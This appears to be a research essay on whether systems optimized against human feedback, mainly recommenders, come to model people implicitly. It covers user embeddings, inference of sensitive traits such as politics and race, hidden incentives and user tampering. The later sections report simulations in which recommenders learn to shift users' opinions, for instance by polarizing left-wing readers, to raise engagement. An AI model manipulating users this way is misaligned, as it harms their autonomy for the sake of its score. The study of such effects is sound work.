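# Whether Optimizing Against Human Responses Amounts to Implicitly Modeling Humans

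## The question and the systems it concerns

Many digital systems are trained on people's reactions to them. A recommender, the software that selects which films, products or posts a user sees, changes with the clicks and ratings it receives, and a chatbot changes with the approval users give its replies. Such training optimizes a system against human responses, meaning that engineers or an automatic procedure adjust the system so that people's measured reactions score higher on some objective. Often nobody has built any psychology into the system. It is an open question whether the training nevertheless leaves a model of people inside it, and what would count as one.

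A film recommender shows how this might happen. In *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Warlop, Lazaric and Mary describe a program that learns to interrupt boredom without being given a definition of boredom. The program suggests a genre, receives a rating and suggests again. It computes a recency score for each genre from a list of its recent suggestions. A suggestion adds 1 to its genre's score if it was one step back, 1/2 if it was two steps back and 1/3 if it was three. The program then uses the ratings to estimate a curve for each genre that links recency to rating. In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, Warlop and colleagues found that as recency rose, ratings of comedies, action films and thrillers fell, while ratings of dramas rose at first and then fell.

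They built simulated viewers from these averages and let the program learn by trial and error. The best schedule for such viewers stops suggesting a favorite genre for a while, which lowers ratings at first but lets that genre's ratings recover. After 2,000 suggestions the program's average rating was 3.54, against 3.555 for the best schedule and 3.536 for a rival that had the true curves from the start but always chose the highest immediate rating. The margin over the rival is thin and rests on four runs. A second simulation, built from 15 days of ad clicks at the advertising company Criteo, gave a wider margin. By the end, the program beat the worse of two fixed displays by 75.8 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for the rival.

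Two people can agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it contains a model of its viewers, because they mean different things by "human model". One can point out that the curves predict how viewers will react to yet another comedy. The other can reply that the curves are averages over ratings, and that the designers supplied half the psychology by choosing to measure recency. A yes or no to the general question is not informative for the same reason. Every trained recommender has a human model if any recorded regularity counts as one, but perhaps none does if only a working imitation of human thought counts. A useful answer has to specify what kind of structure is present and which test revealed it.

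Engineers at TikTok addressed boredom with a hand-written rule. An internal document, which Business Insider (2021) quotes from the New York Times, warned that a user who keeps getting the same kind of video "would quickly get bored and close the app". According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, the engineers proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tags. The software was given only this rule, without the engineers' reasoning about boredom.

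A human model is *explicit* when designers build a separate component to predict people. *SaFRO* (2026), a method for short-video search at the Chinese platform Kuaishou, uses a simulator built to predict whether a user will return the next day. A human model is *implicit* when predictive structure arises in training without anyone designing it. The film recommender falls between the two, since its designers chose the input but the curves came from training.

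### Four kinds of system and one objective

The simplest way to optimize against human responses is the A/B test. A company shows one variant of its product to some users and another variant to others, and keeps the one that performs better. Pinterest tests changes to its home feed this way. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that a version that rewarded recommendations leading to downloads and screenshots raised weekly active users by 0.1 percent. The choice of which variant to keep provides at most one bit of information about people, so most of the insight in the product comes from whoever thought up the variants. The winning variant is also better only on average. Another change at Pinterest improved the overall figures, but engagement among users outside the core group declined when measured over a longer period.

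A recommender fitted to past ratings draws on far more data. In matrix factorization, the classic method, every user and every film gets an *embedding*, a list of learned numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. Training adjusts the numbers when the prediction differs from the real rating. Nobody decides what each position in the list means. Warlop and colleagues object that such predictions are static, because a comedy gets the same predicted rating whether it is the first comedy the user watches that week or the fifth.

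Reinforcement learning removes that limit. A program tries actions, and training adjusts its *policy* to favor those that lead to more reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the program observes to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), which describes systems at Adobe, contrasts policies of this kind with *myopic* ones, which are optimized only for the next click. On a car maker's website, for example, a myopic policy optimized for clicks per visit shows the discount at once, and the visitor takes it or leaves. A policy optimized for clicks per visitor can start with a finance offer and a service deal and show the discount several visits later. A smaller share of visits then ends in a click, but each visitor clicks more in total. The second policy's reward therefore depends partly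 on how today's offer affects later visits.

The remaining kind of system is a language model tuned on user feedback. A language model, the network behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Its makers then gather reactions to its replies, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, and adjust the network so that its replies score better. Many makers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which reply people will prefer. A reward model is an explicit human model because its designers built it to predict people's preferences. Whether the chatbot also acquires a human model is a separate question.

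One formula covers all of these systems:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\;\middle|\;\pi_\theta\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's parameters, its adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta$ is the behavior they produce. $R_t$ is a score computed from a person's reaction at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over people and occasions. Training searches for the parameters with the highest expected total score over $T$ steps. In an A/B test, $\theta$ has only two values. For a recommender fitted to ratings, $T$ is 1 and $R$ is the negative of the prediction error. For a chatbot, $R$ is the approval a reply receives, and for a policy trained on long-run engagement, $T$ covers many visits.

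No term in the formula stands for a mind. In *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) include a hidden state in their mathematical description of recommendation and define it as the state of the user's mind, but their learner observes only clicks, and its reward is the number of clicks. In *CIRS* (2022), simulated users follow a "feel bored then quit" rule, and boredom affects the score only by ending the session, which stops the total from growing.

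People enter the formula through the average, because their reactions determine which parameters score highest. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports a simulation in which similar videos prolonged viewing and variety shortened it. Training on watch time with those viewers would presumably favor repetition, whereas training on Warlop's viewers favored alternation. If the objective and the algorithm stay the same and only the people differ, any difference between the resulting policies must come from the people. The trained parameters therefore carry at least some information about them. How much they must carry is less clear. *SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023), which presents a simulator for testing recommenders, argues that optimizing engagement effectively does not require perfect knowledge of how users work.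 That is surely right, but it could still require anything from a little knowledge to nearly perfect knowledge.

### Learning with and without a model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls a reinforcement learning method *model-based* if it learns or uses a predictor of the environment and plans with it, and *model-free* if it learns a policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience. The film recommender is model-based. It estimates the rating curves, computes how each suggestion will change its list of recent suggestions, and plans several steps ahead. One of the Adobe systems is model-free. It uses logged visits to estimate how many future clicks each offer will bring, without predicting what the visitor will do in between. The question of implicit models arises most clearly for model-free systems, because their designers put in no predictor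 that an inspector could point to.

In the strict sense, a *world model* predicts how the environment changes after each action. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation that captures some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with prediction or decisions. He remarks that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. The film recommender and probably every competent recommender have world models under the broad definition, so the question is open only under the strict one.

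### Learners from scratch and pretrained models

Systems also differ in what they have learned before feedback begins. A recommender or game-playing policy that learns from scratch starts with random parameters, so any structure later found in it that tracks people came from the responses or from inputs the designers chose, such as the recency score. A language model has already trained on an enormous record of human life when its feedback training starts. Zhu notes that this text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word may produce implicit representations of the world as a by-product. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about building advanced AI around human models. They expect an AI that trains in a computer-generated environment to be much less likely to develop such models than one that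 trains on human text and video.

This affects what we can conclude from a finding. If an inspector discovers that a chatbot tuned on user ratings tracks how old its user seems to be, that alone does not show that the tuning produced the age estimate. The network could have learned to estimate age earlier, from training on novels and forum posts. To attribute the estimate to the ratings, the inspector would have to compare the network before and after tuning. A recommender trained from scratch on clicks does not need this comparison because it had no earlier training.

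Some recent systems are harder to classify. The recommender in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) first learns to predict the next step in long sequences of user behavior, then goes through reinforcement learning against a reward model. It has therefore learned a great deal about shoppers and viewers before anyone optimizes its output, even though it was not trained on novels.

### Four grades of human model

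In this report, a *human model* is anything inside a system that represents people and can be used to predict them. Human models come in four grades, ordered by how far their predictions extend beyond the data.

*Response statistics* are recorded patterns in which outputs get which reactions. For the Criteo simulation, Warlop and colleagues calculated the click rate of each display after each of the 1,024 possible sequences of the last ten displays. The table shows any drop in clicks after repetition, but it has no entry for the person who clicks.

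A *trait representation* is an internal variable that tracks a lasting feature of a person, such as age, skill or personality. Theocharous and colleagues mention that some people have a low "propensity to listen" to recommendations. If a recommender contained a number that stayed low for those people whatever the product, that number would be a trait representation.

A *dynamics model* predicts how a person's state will change in response to what the system does. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) contains an explicit one, a simulated user who becomes bored with a category once five or more of the last ten clicked items belong to it. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a more general model, in which the item a user consumes affects both immediate engagement and the user's hidden state afterward. An implicit dynamics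 model would be structure in a trained policy that functions like such a rule, although nobody wrote one.

A *human simulator* reproduces a person's reasoning well enough to predict responses in new situations. The artificial users in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) are explicitly meant to meet this standard. Each has a persona, marks the items on a page as worth watching or skipping, infers its own current fatigue, curiosity and boredom, weighs the available actions, and then clicks, searches or leaves. A simulator can also be separate from the system it helps to train. *SimRec* (2026) trains a recommendation agent on a simulated user whose current need the agent cannot see directly, but using a human model in training does not settle whether the agent itself comes to contain one.

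By these definitions, the film recommender has response statistics. Its "state" is a list of its own recent suggestions, which describes the program rather than the viewer. This lower grade is safer than a dynamics model because the program applies the same curves to a viewer who loves repetition and to one who hates it. One could still argue for a dynamics model, because the recency of comedies stands in for the viewer's weariness of them, and the program does compute how recency will change.

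### Three families of criteria

Deciding which grade a system has reached requires a criterion, and the proposed criteria fall into three families. Behavioral criteria look at what the system does, including with people and situations absent from its training, but different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) proves that when several options are equally rewarding and users tire of each at the same known rate, the best policy is to cycle through them in order. An observer would see a system that favors variety, but a fixed rotation that an engineer wrote in one line would look the same.

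Theories of representation specify what makes an internal state *about* a person rather than merely correlated with one. For example, a number in an embedding may correlate with users' age only because older users log in earlier in the day. Whether that number represents age, login time, or nothing depends on what representation requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

Internal inspection examines a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the user's age, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with an *intervention*. They change the activations, for instance so that the probe's output changes from "twenty" to "sixty", and check whether the system's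 recommendations change as they would for an older user.

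## What user embeddings come to contain

Matrix factorization is a good first case because its designers don't have to tell the program anything about people. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, contrast it with content filtering, which requires someone to describe the items or users beforehand. For the internet radio service Pandora, for example, trained music analysts score each song on hundreds of characteristics. Matrix factorization needs only a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating wherever a user has given one. Most cells are empty, and the program predicts the missing ratings.

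### From a table of ratings to a vector for each person

In the mathematics, each embedding is a vector: $p_u$ for user $u$ and $q_i$ for item $i$, both of the same length, often between 20 and 100 numbers. The sum of products that predicts a rating is their dot product, $\hat r_{ui}=q_i^{\top}p_u$. Training looks for the vectors that minimize

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa}\left(r_{ui}-q_i^{\top}p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

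where $\kappa$ is the set of cells with known ratings. The squared term measures how far the predictions are from those ratings. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes large numbers, which keeps the vectors from fitting the quirks of a few ratings.

A common procedure starts with arbitrary vectors and goes through the ratings one at a time. For each rating it computes the error $e_{ui}=r_{ui}-q_i^{\top}p_u$ and adjusts both vectors by a small step $\gamma$:

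$$q_i\leftarrow q_i+\gamma\,(e_{ui}\,p_u-\lambda q_i),\qquad p_u\leftarrow p_u+\gamma\,(e_{ui}\,q_i-\lambda p_u)$$

If the prediction was too low, the user's vector moves in the direction of the film's vector, and vice versa. Over many passes, people who like the same films tend to end up with similar vectors.

Suppose four people rate three films from 1 to 5, and a program assigns one number to each person and each film. It predicts a rating by multiplying the person's number by the film's and adding 3, the midpoint of the scale.

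| | Slasher film (1) | War film (1) | Cartoon (−1) | Learned number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | no rating | 2 |

The numbers in brackets belong to the films. Before training, Ana's number might be 0.5 and the slasher film's 0.4. Their product is 0.2, but Ana's rating is −2 relative to the midpoint, so the error is −2.2. With a step of 0.1 and no penalty, the update lowers Ana's number to 0.412 and the film's to 0.29, which reduces their product to about 0.12. After many steps, the numbers can settle at the values in the table, which reproduce all eleven ratings exactly. They also predict that Dev would give the cartoon a 1.

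Suppose the four had filled in a questionnaire on squeamishness, and Ana scored 9 out of 10, Ben 7, Carla 3 and Dev 1. The program never received those scores, yet each one equals 5 minus twice the person's learned number. The training has produced an unlabeled squeamishness scale. Flipping the sign of every number in the table would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the mathematics doesn't determine which end is squeamish.

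### Why a shared trait is a cheap way to predict choices

The program learns this scale because it can store only a few numbers per person. Storing each opinion separately would take 1,000 numbers per person for a catalog of 1,000 films. If squeamishness affects most of those opinions, one number per person and one per film will predict a large part of them. Training favors numbers that improve many predictions because they reduce the squared error more than numbers that improve only a few.

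Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of over 17,000 films for a public prediction contest, and Koren and colleagues examined the two most important dimensions their method found in them. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience to serious films with strong female leads. The other ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. The method had no information about genres or audiences. Because the customers were anonymous, the interpretation of each dimension rests on the films at either end. *Latent Geometry of Taste*, which used 32 million film ratings from MovieLens, likewise found clusters of genres that emerged without labels. In its tests, models with short vectors predicted new ratings better than models with longer ones, which suggests that shorter vectors improve prediction as well as saving memory.

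Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, turn the intuition into a theorem. Let $v$ be a person's real response, $\hat v$ the system's prediction and $d$ a trait. $H[v|d]$ is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the trait is known, and $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. Then

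$$I(v;\hat v)>H[v|d]\;\Rightarrow\; I(\hat v;d)>0$$

In words, if the predictions are informative enough about the ratings, they must carry some information about the trait. With the items held fixed, the prediction depends only on the user's vector, so the vector must carry at least as much information about the trait. In the table above, the squeamishness score determines every rating of a given film, so any prediction better than guesswork must reveal something about squeamishness.

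Resheff and colleagues conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks any user characteristic, but the theorem doesn't support so broad a claim. Suppose that knowing people's ages removes only 5 percent of the uncertainty about their ratings. The theorem's condition then holds only if the system's predictions remove more than 95 percent, and human taste is hardly that predictable. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to traits that only weakly predict ratings, and only measurement can show whether the vectors contain them.

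Some traits should not appear in the vectors. Left-handedness presumably has no effect on film ratings, so using a number to encode it would not reduce error. A fear of flying may shape every holiday a person takes, but a film site has no record of holidays. Other traits affect the ratings but are recorded outside the vectors. Koren and colleagues describe a critical viewer, Joe, who rates everything 0.3 stars below average. Their fuller model records this tendency in a separate number for each user, so Joe's vector represents only what he likes.

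### Traits that researchers inferred from records of behavior

The best-known evidence that choices reveal personality comes from Facebook. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers and the pages and statements they had Liked, an average of about 170 each. They compressed the table of users and Likes to 100 numbers per person with singular value decomposition, a close relative of matrix factorization, without using any trait labels. They then fitted regressions to predict questionnaire scores and profile details from these numbers, and tested them on people left out of the fitting.

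For traits with two categories, accuracy is the probability of correctly identifying which of two people, one from each group, belongs to which group, so guessing would score 50 percent. Accuracy was 95 percent for African Americans and Caucasian Americans, 93 percent for men and women, 85 percent for Democrats and Republicans, and 60 percent for whether a person's parents had separated before he or she turned 21. Predicted and actual age correlated at 0.75.

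Personality was harder to predict. Psychologists commonly describe it with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the rest. Kosinski and colleagues point out that when people took the openness questionnaire twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes were almost as informative as the test. That comparison makes Likes look more informative than they are, because the questionnaire had only 20 items for all five traits. The correlation was only 0.17 for satisfaction with life, the measure closest to a passing psychological state. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that Likes accumulate over too long a period to reflect changes of mood.

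*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) followed with a larger study of 86,220 volunteers, who completed a 100-item questionnaire. Computer judgments based on Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. The computer judgments also predicted other facts about the volunteers, including their health, their politics and their substance use, better than the friends' judgments did. In some of these areas they were more accurate than predictions from the volunteers' own personality ratings, so they captured more than people's habits of filling in questionnaires.

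Later work has mostly confirmed a moderate effect. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which correlations between social-media traces and the Big Five ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16 percent of the variation between people. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* examined the tendency toward compulsive use of social networks, which is closer to a condition than a trait, and also found moderate predictive power.

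Some recent studies assign personalities to users without asking them anything. *PUB* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer the Big Five traits from Amazon shopping records and reviews. Its instructions link openness to variety of purchases, for instance, and conscientiousness to regular shopping times. *PerFairX* (2025) infers the same traits from people's favorite genres, the spread of their ratings and similar signs, and links openness to indie music and jazz. Neither procedure checks the scores against a questionnaire. *PUB* reports low neuroticism among reviewers and interprets this as lower emotional stability, although low neuroticism ordinarily means higher stability.

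*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) uses a language model to write five candidate personas for each user, each with an age, an occupation and Big Five scores, and keeps the one that best fits the user's history. On MovieLens, simulated users with a persona predicted ratings with an error of 0.50 stars, compared with 0.58 without one. This supports the claim that trait descriptions are compact predictors, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, since the method chooses them for how well they fit the user's history.

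These studies all show that traits are reflected in behavior, but none finds a trait in the vectors of a recommender that was already making recommendations. Kosinski and colleagues come closest because their 100 numbers were formed without trait labels, but they built those numbers themselves, and no system used them to choose what people saw.

### Traits in the recommender's own vectors

Resheff and colleagues trained a standard ranking recommender on about a million film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users, without giving it their age or gender. They then trained a probe to predict both traits from the user vectors. With vectors of 50 numbers, the probe identified gender correctly for 77.8 percent of users, compared with 71.7 percent for always guessing "male". It placed 44.9 percent of users in the correct one of seven age groups, compared with 34.7 percent for always guessing the largest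 group. The vectors contain some information about both traits, but a gain of six percentage points on gender is much less than a detailed profile would require.

Item embeddings can also contain information about gender. In *Evaluating Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Models*, researchers predicted users' gender from the vectors a recommender had learned for podcasts. A team that reuses such vectors in another product can therefore bring gender information into it, even after deleting gender from its own data.

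The evidence is stronger for politics. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, trained a recommender on what nearly 40,000 users of the social network X had shared. The trained model arranged users along a left-right axis that was independent of age and gender. They then altered users' positions on this axis and examined how the recommendations changed in political leaning, diversity and relevance. This addresses the question more directly than a probe alone because it tests how the recommender uses the information. However, they studied a recommender trained for the experiment rather than a deployed one.

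*Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (2026) examines the deployed system. X does not publish its vectors, so the researchers approximated them from what is publicly known about the design and from recommendations that 682 French volunteers donated through a browser plug-in. The reconstruction covers more than 26,000 users. The researchers claim that one direction in it correlates with left-right position, that this direction does not significantly align with those for other relevant attributes, and that a user's position along it affects the recommendations. If the reconstruction is faithful, which only X could confirm, a commercial recommender has acquired a political scale that its engineers did not ask for.

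### Representations that hold more than the objective asked for

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call this kind of surplus *overlearning*, meaning that a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognize sensitive attributes outside that objective. Their main examples are networks that process photographs and text. One network learned to classify faces as male or female from a set of more than 23,000 photographs in which gender and race were almost uncorrelated. A second classifier, given only the first network's internal numbers, identified race correctly in 62 percent of test photographs, compared with 43 percent for always guessing the most common race.

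Song and Shmatikov then trained the gender network on faces of a single race. When they gave it faces of four races, the second classifier still identified race with 61 to 62 percent accuracy. Telling races apart cannot have reduced the error during that training, because every face was of the same race. The argument that a network learns traits because they make prediction easier therefore does not explain this result. A more likely explanation is that features useful for judging gender, such as the shape of a face, also differ between races, and that a photograph shows race whatever the network was trained to do.

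A user vector in matrix factorization is learned entirely from ratings, so a trait can enter it only through its effect on ratings or on which items a person rated. Something like overlearning may still occur, with the vector picking up trait information that doesn't improve recommendations. In tests by Resheff and colleagues, vectors of 50 numbers revealed slightly more about gender than vectors of 10 but produced worse recommendations. The film a user watched last appeared among the top ten suggestions for 2.65 percent of users with the longer vectors, compared with 3.05 percent with the shorter ones. The difference in gender information is small, however, and a longer vector also gives the probe more numbers to use.

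*Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) treats leaks of private attributes from recommenders' user vectors as part of the same general risk. Much of the research it cites is on removing those attributes through training.

### Whether the trait is in the system or in the labels

A skeptic can object that these studies find traits only because researchers supply them. People's choices already reflect their politics, and the researchers use a classifier to match those choices to a list of who is left-wing. On this view, the vectors contain only patterns of taste, which the researchers label "ideology."

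An implicit model can only get its information from the data, so that source is no objection. What matters is whether the system keeps the information. *Tube2Vec* (2023) compared three sets of vectors, for YouTube channels rather than users, built from YouTube's recommendations, the channels' content and how people shared the channels on social media. Political leanings predicted from the recommendation vectors had a rank correlation of 0.49 with existing labels, compared with 0.37 for content and 0.67 for sharing. YouTube's recommendations thus reflected politics better than the content did, though not as well as people's own sharing behavior.

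The point about labels is more serious, because a flexible classifier with enough labels can find some trace of almost anything in a rich record. *Bridging Systems* (2023) says that a platform's user vectors describe people's past behavior "and, by implication, their opinions, preferences, and worldview". The skeptic can reply that whoever interprets the vectors supplies that implication. A vector might also do no more than identify a person. Beková and Alves show that a few ratings can be enough to pick one person out of a film database, and a vector that only identified Ana would let anyone with a list of names and ages look up her age.

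But the fingerprint explanation fails when a probe succeeds with people whose labels it has never seen. Resheff and colleagues cross-validated their probe, fitting it on some users and scoring it on others. If the vectors were only fingerprints, fitting the probe to some users' ages would not help it predict anyone else's. For that to work, people of similar age must have vectors that resemble each other in some consistent way, and that resemblance existed before anyone supplied an age. We need the labels to discover what the pattern means, just as someone needed the questionnaire to recognize squeamishness in the table of four viewers.

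Matrix factorization also guarantees that the information affects predictions. Any direction in the vector space, written as a vector $a$ of length 1, contributes $(q_i^{\top}a)(p_u^{\top}a)$ to the prediction, which is the item's position along that direction times the user's. If both films and users differ along the direction that tracks age, the predictions must depend on it. Larger neural networks offer no such guarantee, because later layers may not use what earlier ones compute. Researchers have to intervene on these networks to test whether predictions depend on the information.

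The skeptic can still fairly object that the direction that best predicts age may be a taste for old films. It would then place a twenty-year-old who loves silent comedies among pensioners, and the system would be right to keep recommending silent comedies. The vector would be tracking the taste, and age only as far as the two correlate. Faverjon and colleagues' axis is harder to dismiss because it is independent of age and gender, but it too comes from what people shared, not from what they believe. Whether a taste that tracks a trait thereby represents it is a question for theories of representation.

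### The grade that the evidence supports

User vectors clearly go beyond response statistics, because each vector stays with its user and predicts reactions to thousands of films the user has not seen. Each vector therefore represents a trait, at least in the modest sense of a lasting taste. The evidence supports the view that vectors also capture political leaning, a trait people would recognize in themselves, and it shows weaker signs of age and gender. The evidence for personality is indirect. The correlations, at most 0.56, come from models that researchers fitted to Likes and other traces, so they show only what a recommender's vectors could contain.

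These embeddings do not contain a dynamics model. Koren and colleagues let a user's vector change over time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later, but in their formula the vector depends on the date and not on what the system has recommended. The model therefore cannot predict whether recommending more crime dramas would move a viewer's taste further toward them, although it can record that the taste has moved.

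## How trained systems learn to influence the people they serve

Even without a dynamics model, a system can learn to change people's tastes, because training strengthens whatever raises the score.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score rises if it gets better at predicting, but also if its users become easier to predict. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's users or inputs that the system's own outputs cause. The change may affect who the users are. Inflammatory news, for example, can drive moderate readers away and leave an audience with similar tastes. It may also affect what a given user wants, since people tend to find a false story more believable after seeing it once. Such shifts are not always bad. A collision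 alarm is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, which changes its own data.

### Hidden incentives

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, a system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior would raise its score. The incentive is *hidden* from a learner if, even with unlimited capacity and training, the learner would not adopt the behavior more often than chance. For example, a news recommender may have an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict, but that incentive stays hidden if training never connects the articles it shows with who reads the site later. A different training method can reveal the incentive even when the objective stays the same.

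In one test environment, a program plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperated last time, it earns 0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If it defected last time, it earns −0.5 for defecting and −1 for cooperating. Defecting therefore always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next reward by a full point. No people take part. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to create better conditions later, as a recommender would if it showed unpopular articles in order to change its audience. The designers want the program to be myopic, so it passes if it defects.

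Ordinary reinforcement learning on the immediate reward passed almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed.

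This happens partly because the outer loop compares scores after several moves. By then, a copy that has been cooperating is scoring more because of its earlier moves, and the outer loop duplicates it. Some programs also failed when the outer loop compared scores after every move, and the delay cannot explain those failures. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the outer loop also exploits a correlation, because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated one move earlier and so starts from better conditions. To check this, they ran a method that has no outer loop but could pick up the same correlation. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

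Each policy in these programs is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting, and one number cannot hold a model of how present moves affect later rewards. The outer loop has no such model either, since it only compares scores and copies the policies that score highest. Optimization can therefore select behavior that exploits its own later effects even when no part of the system models those effects. So a shift in users' tastes caused by a recommender is weak evidence that it models the users.

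### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network receives the reader's type, predicts which article the reader will click and chooses one for the top position. Readers become more interested in whatever topic appears there. Their loyalty to the site rises or falls with their interest in the top article.

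Population-based training, which here selected for accuracy, improved the predictions faster than ordinary training. The readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed sooner. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the site. The additional drift appeared only among networks more than 60 percent accurate. The environment makes some drift inevitable, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it. The network needs only response statistics for each type of reader, and the designers supply the types.

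As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve its conditions then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level, although cooperation could still reach 20 percent in populations of ten. On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit that setting because the copies of the site grow apart, so the best behavior on one may not be the best on another.

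### Why the time horizon matters

Long-horizon reinforcement learning accounts for later effects by design. Suppose a recommender has two turns with a viewer who clicks on 40 percent of cookery videos and 30 percent of true-crime videos. Recommending one true-crime video raises the chance of a click on the next true-crime video to 60 percent, whereas recommending cookery videos changes nothing.

A myopic recommender shows cookery both times, because 0.40 is more than 0.30, and expects 0.80 clicks in total. A long-horizon recommender compares that with 0.30 for true crime now plus 0.60 for true crime next time. The total is 0.90, so it starts with true crime. If $\gamma$ is the weight that training gives to the later click, true crime is the better opening when

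$$0.30+0.60\,\gamma>0.40+0.40\,\gamma,$$

that is, when $\gamma$ is greater than 0.5. The viewer is the same in both cases, and only the horizon decides whether the recommender changes the viewer's taste.

A model-free recommender can learn which opening is better by averaging the clicks that follow each one. For the first turn it needs only the two averages, 0.90 and 0.80, and neither includes any information about whether tastes changed. The 0.90 would be the same if viewers' tastes stayed fixed and they came back only because the true-crime videos ended on a cliffhanger. A planner that predicts the rise from 30 to 60 percent has a dynamics model, but it makes the same recommendations.

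A myopic recommender does not need predictions beyond the next click, and a theorem about myopic agents supports this. But it can still shift a viewer's tastes. If it shows the viewer one true-crime video while exploring, its estimate for true crime rises to 0.60, and it then chooses true crime every time.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that learn to maximize clicks over a whole series of recommendations. They define *user tampering* as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to increase later engagement. They compare the learned policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the recommender counts as exploiting user tampering. This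 criterion depends only on behavior, so a recommender can meet it whatever its internal workings.

The recommender never observes users' opinions directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An article can change these hidden interests, which affects later clicks and therefore the reward, even though the system has no variable for the interests.

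In their simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Whenever the recommender shows such a user a right-wing article, the user becomes more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75 percent. This rule is a crude version of an effect found in field studies, where exposure to opposing views increased polarization. The recommender uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. The state records, for each type of source, how many articles the recommender has shown and how many of those the user has clicked.

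With left-wing users, the trained recommender began with centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session, although these users rarely clicked on them. By the second half, these users had become more left-wing, and it showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already preferred. A simple recommender that picked at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source did nearly as well. Even so, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that repeated training kept producing the tampering policy.

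The recommender has to distinguish left-wing from right-wing users, but the click counts its designers chose to record already do that. Beyond those counts, it needs only a table of expected future clicks for each combination of counts. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that the recommender recognizes its lack of influence over centrists, but such a table would produce the same behavior without containing anything that corresponds to that recognition.

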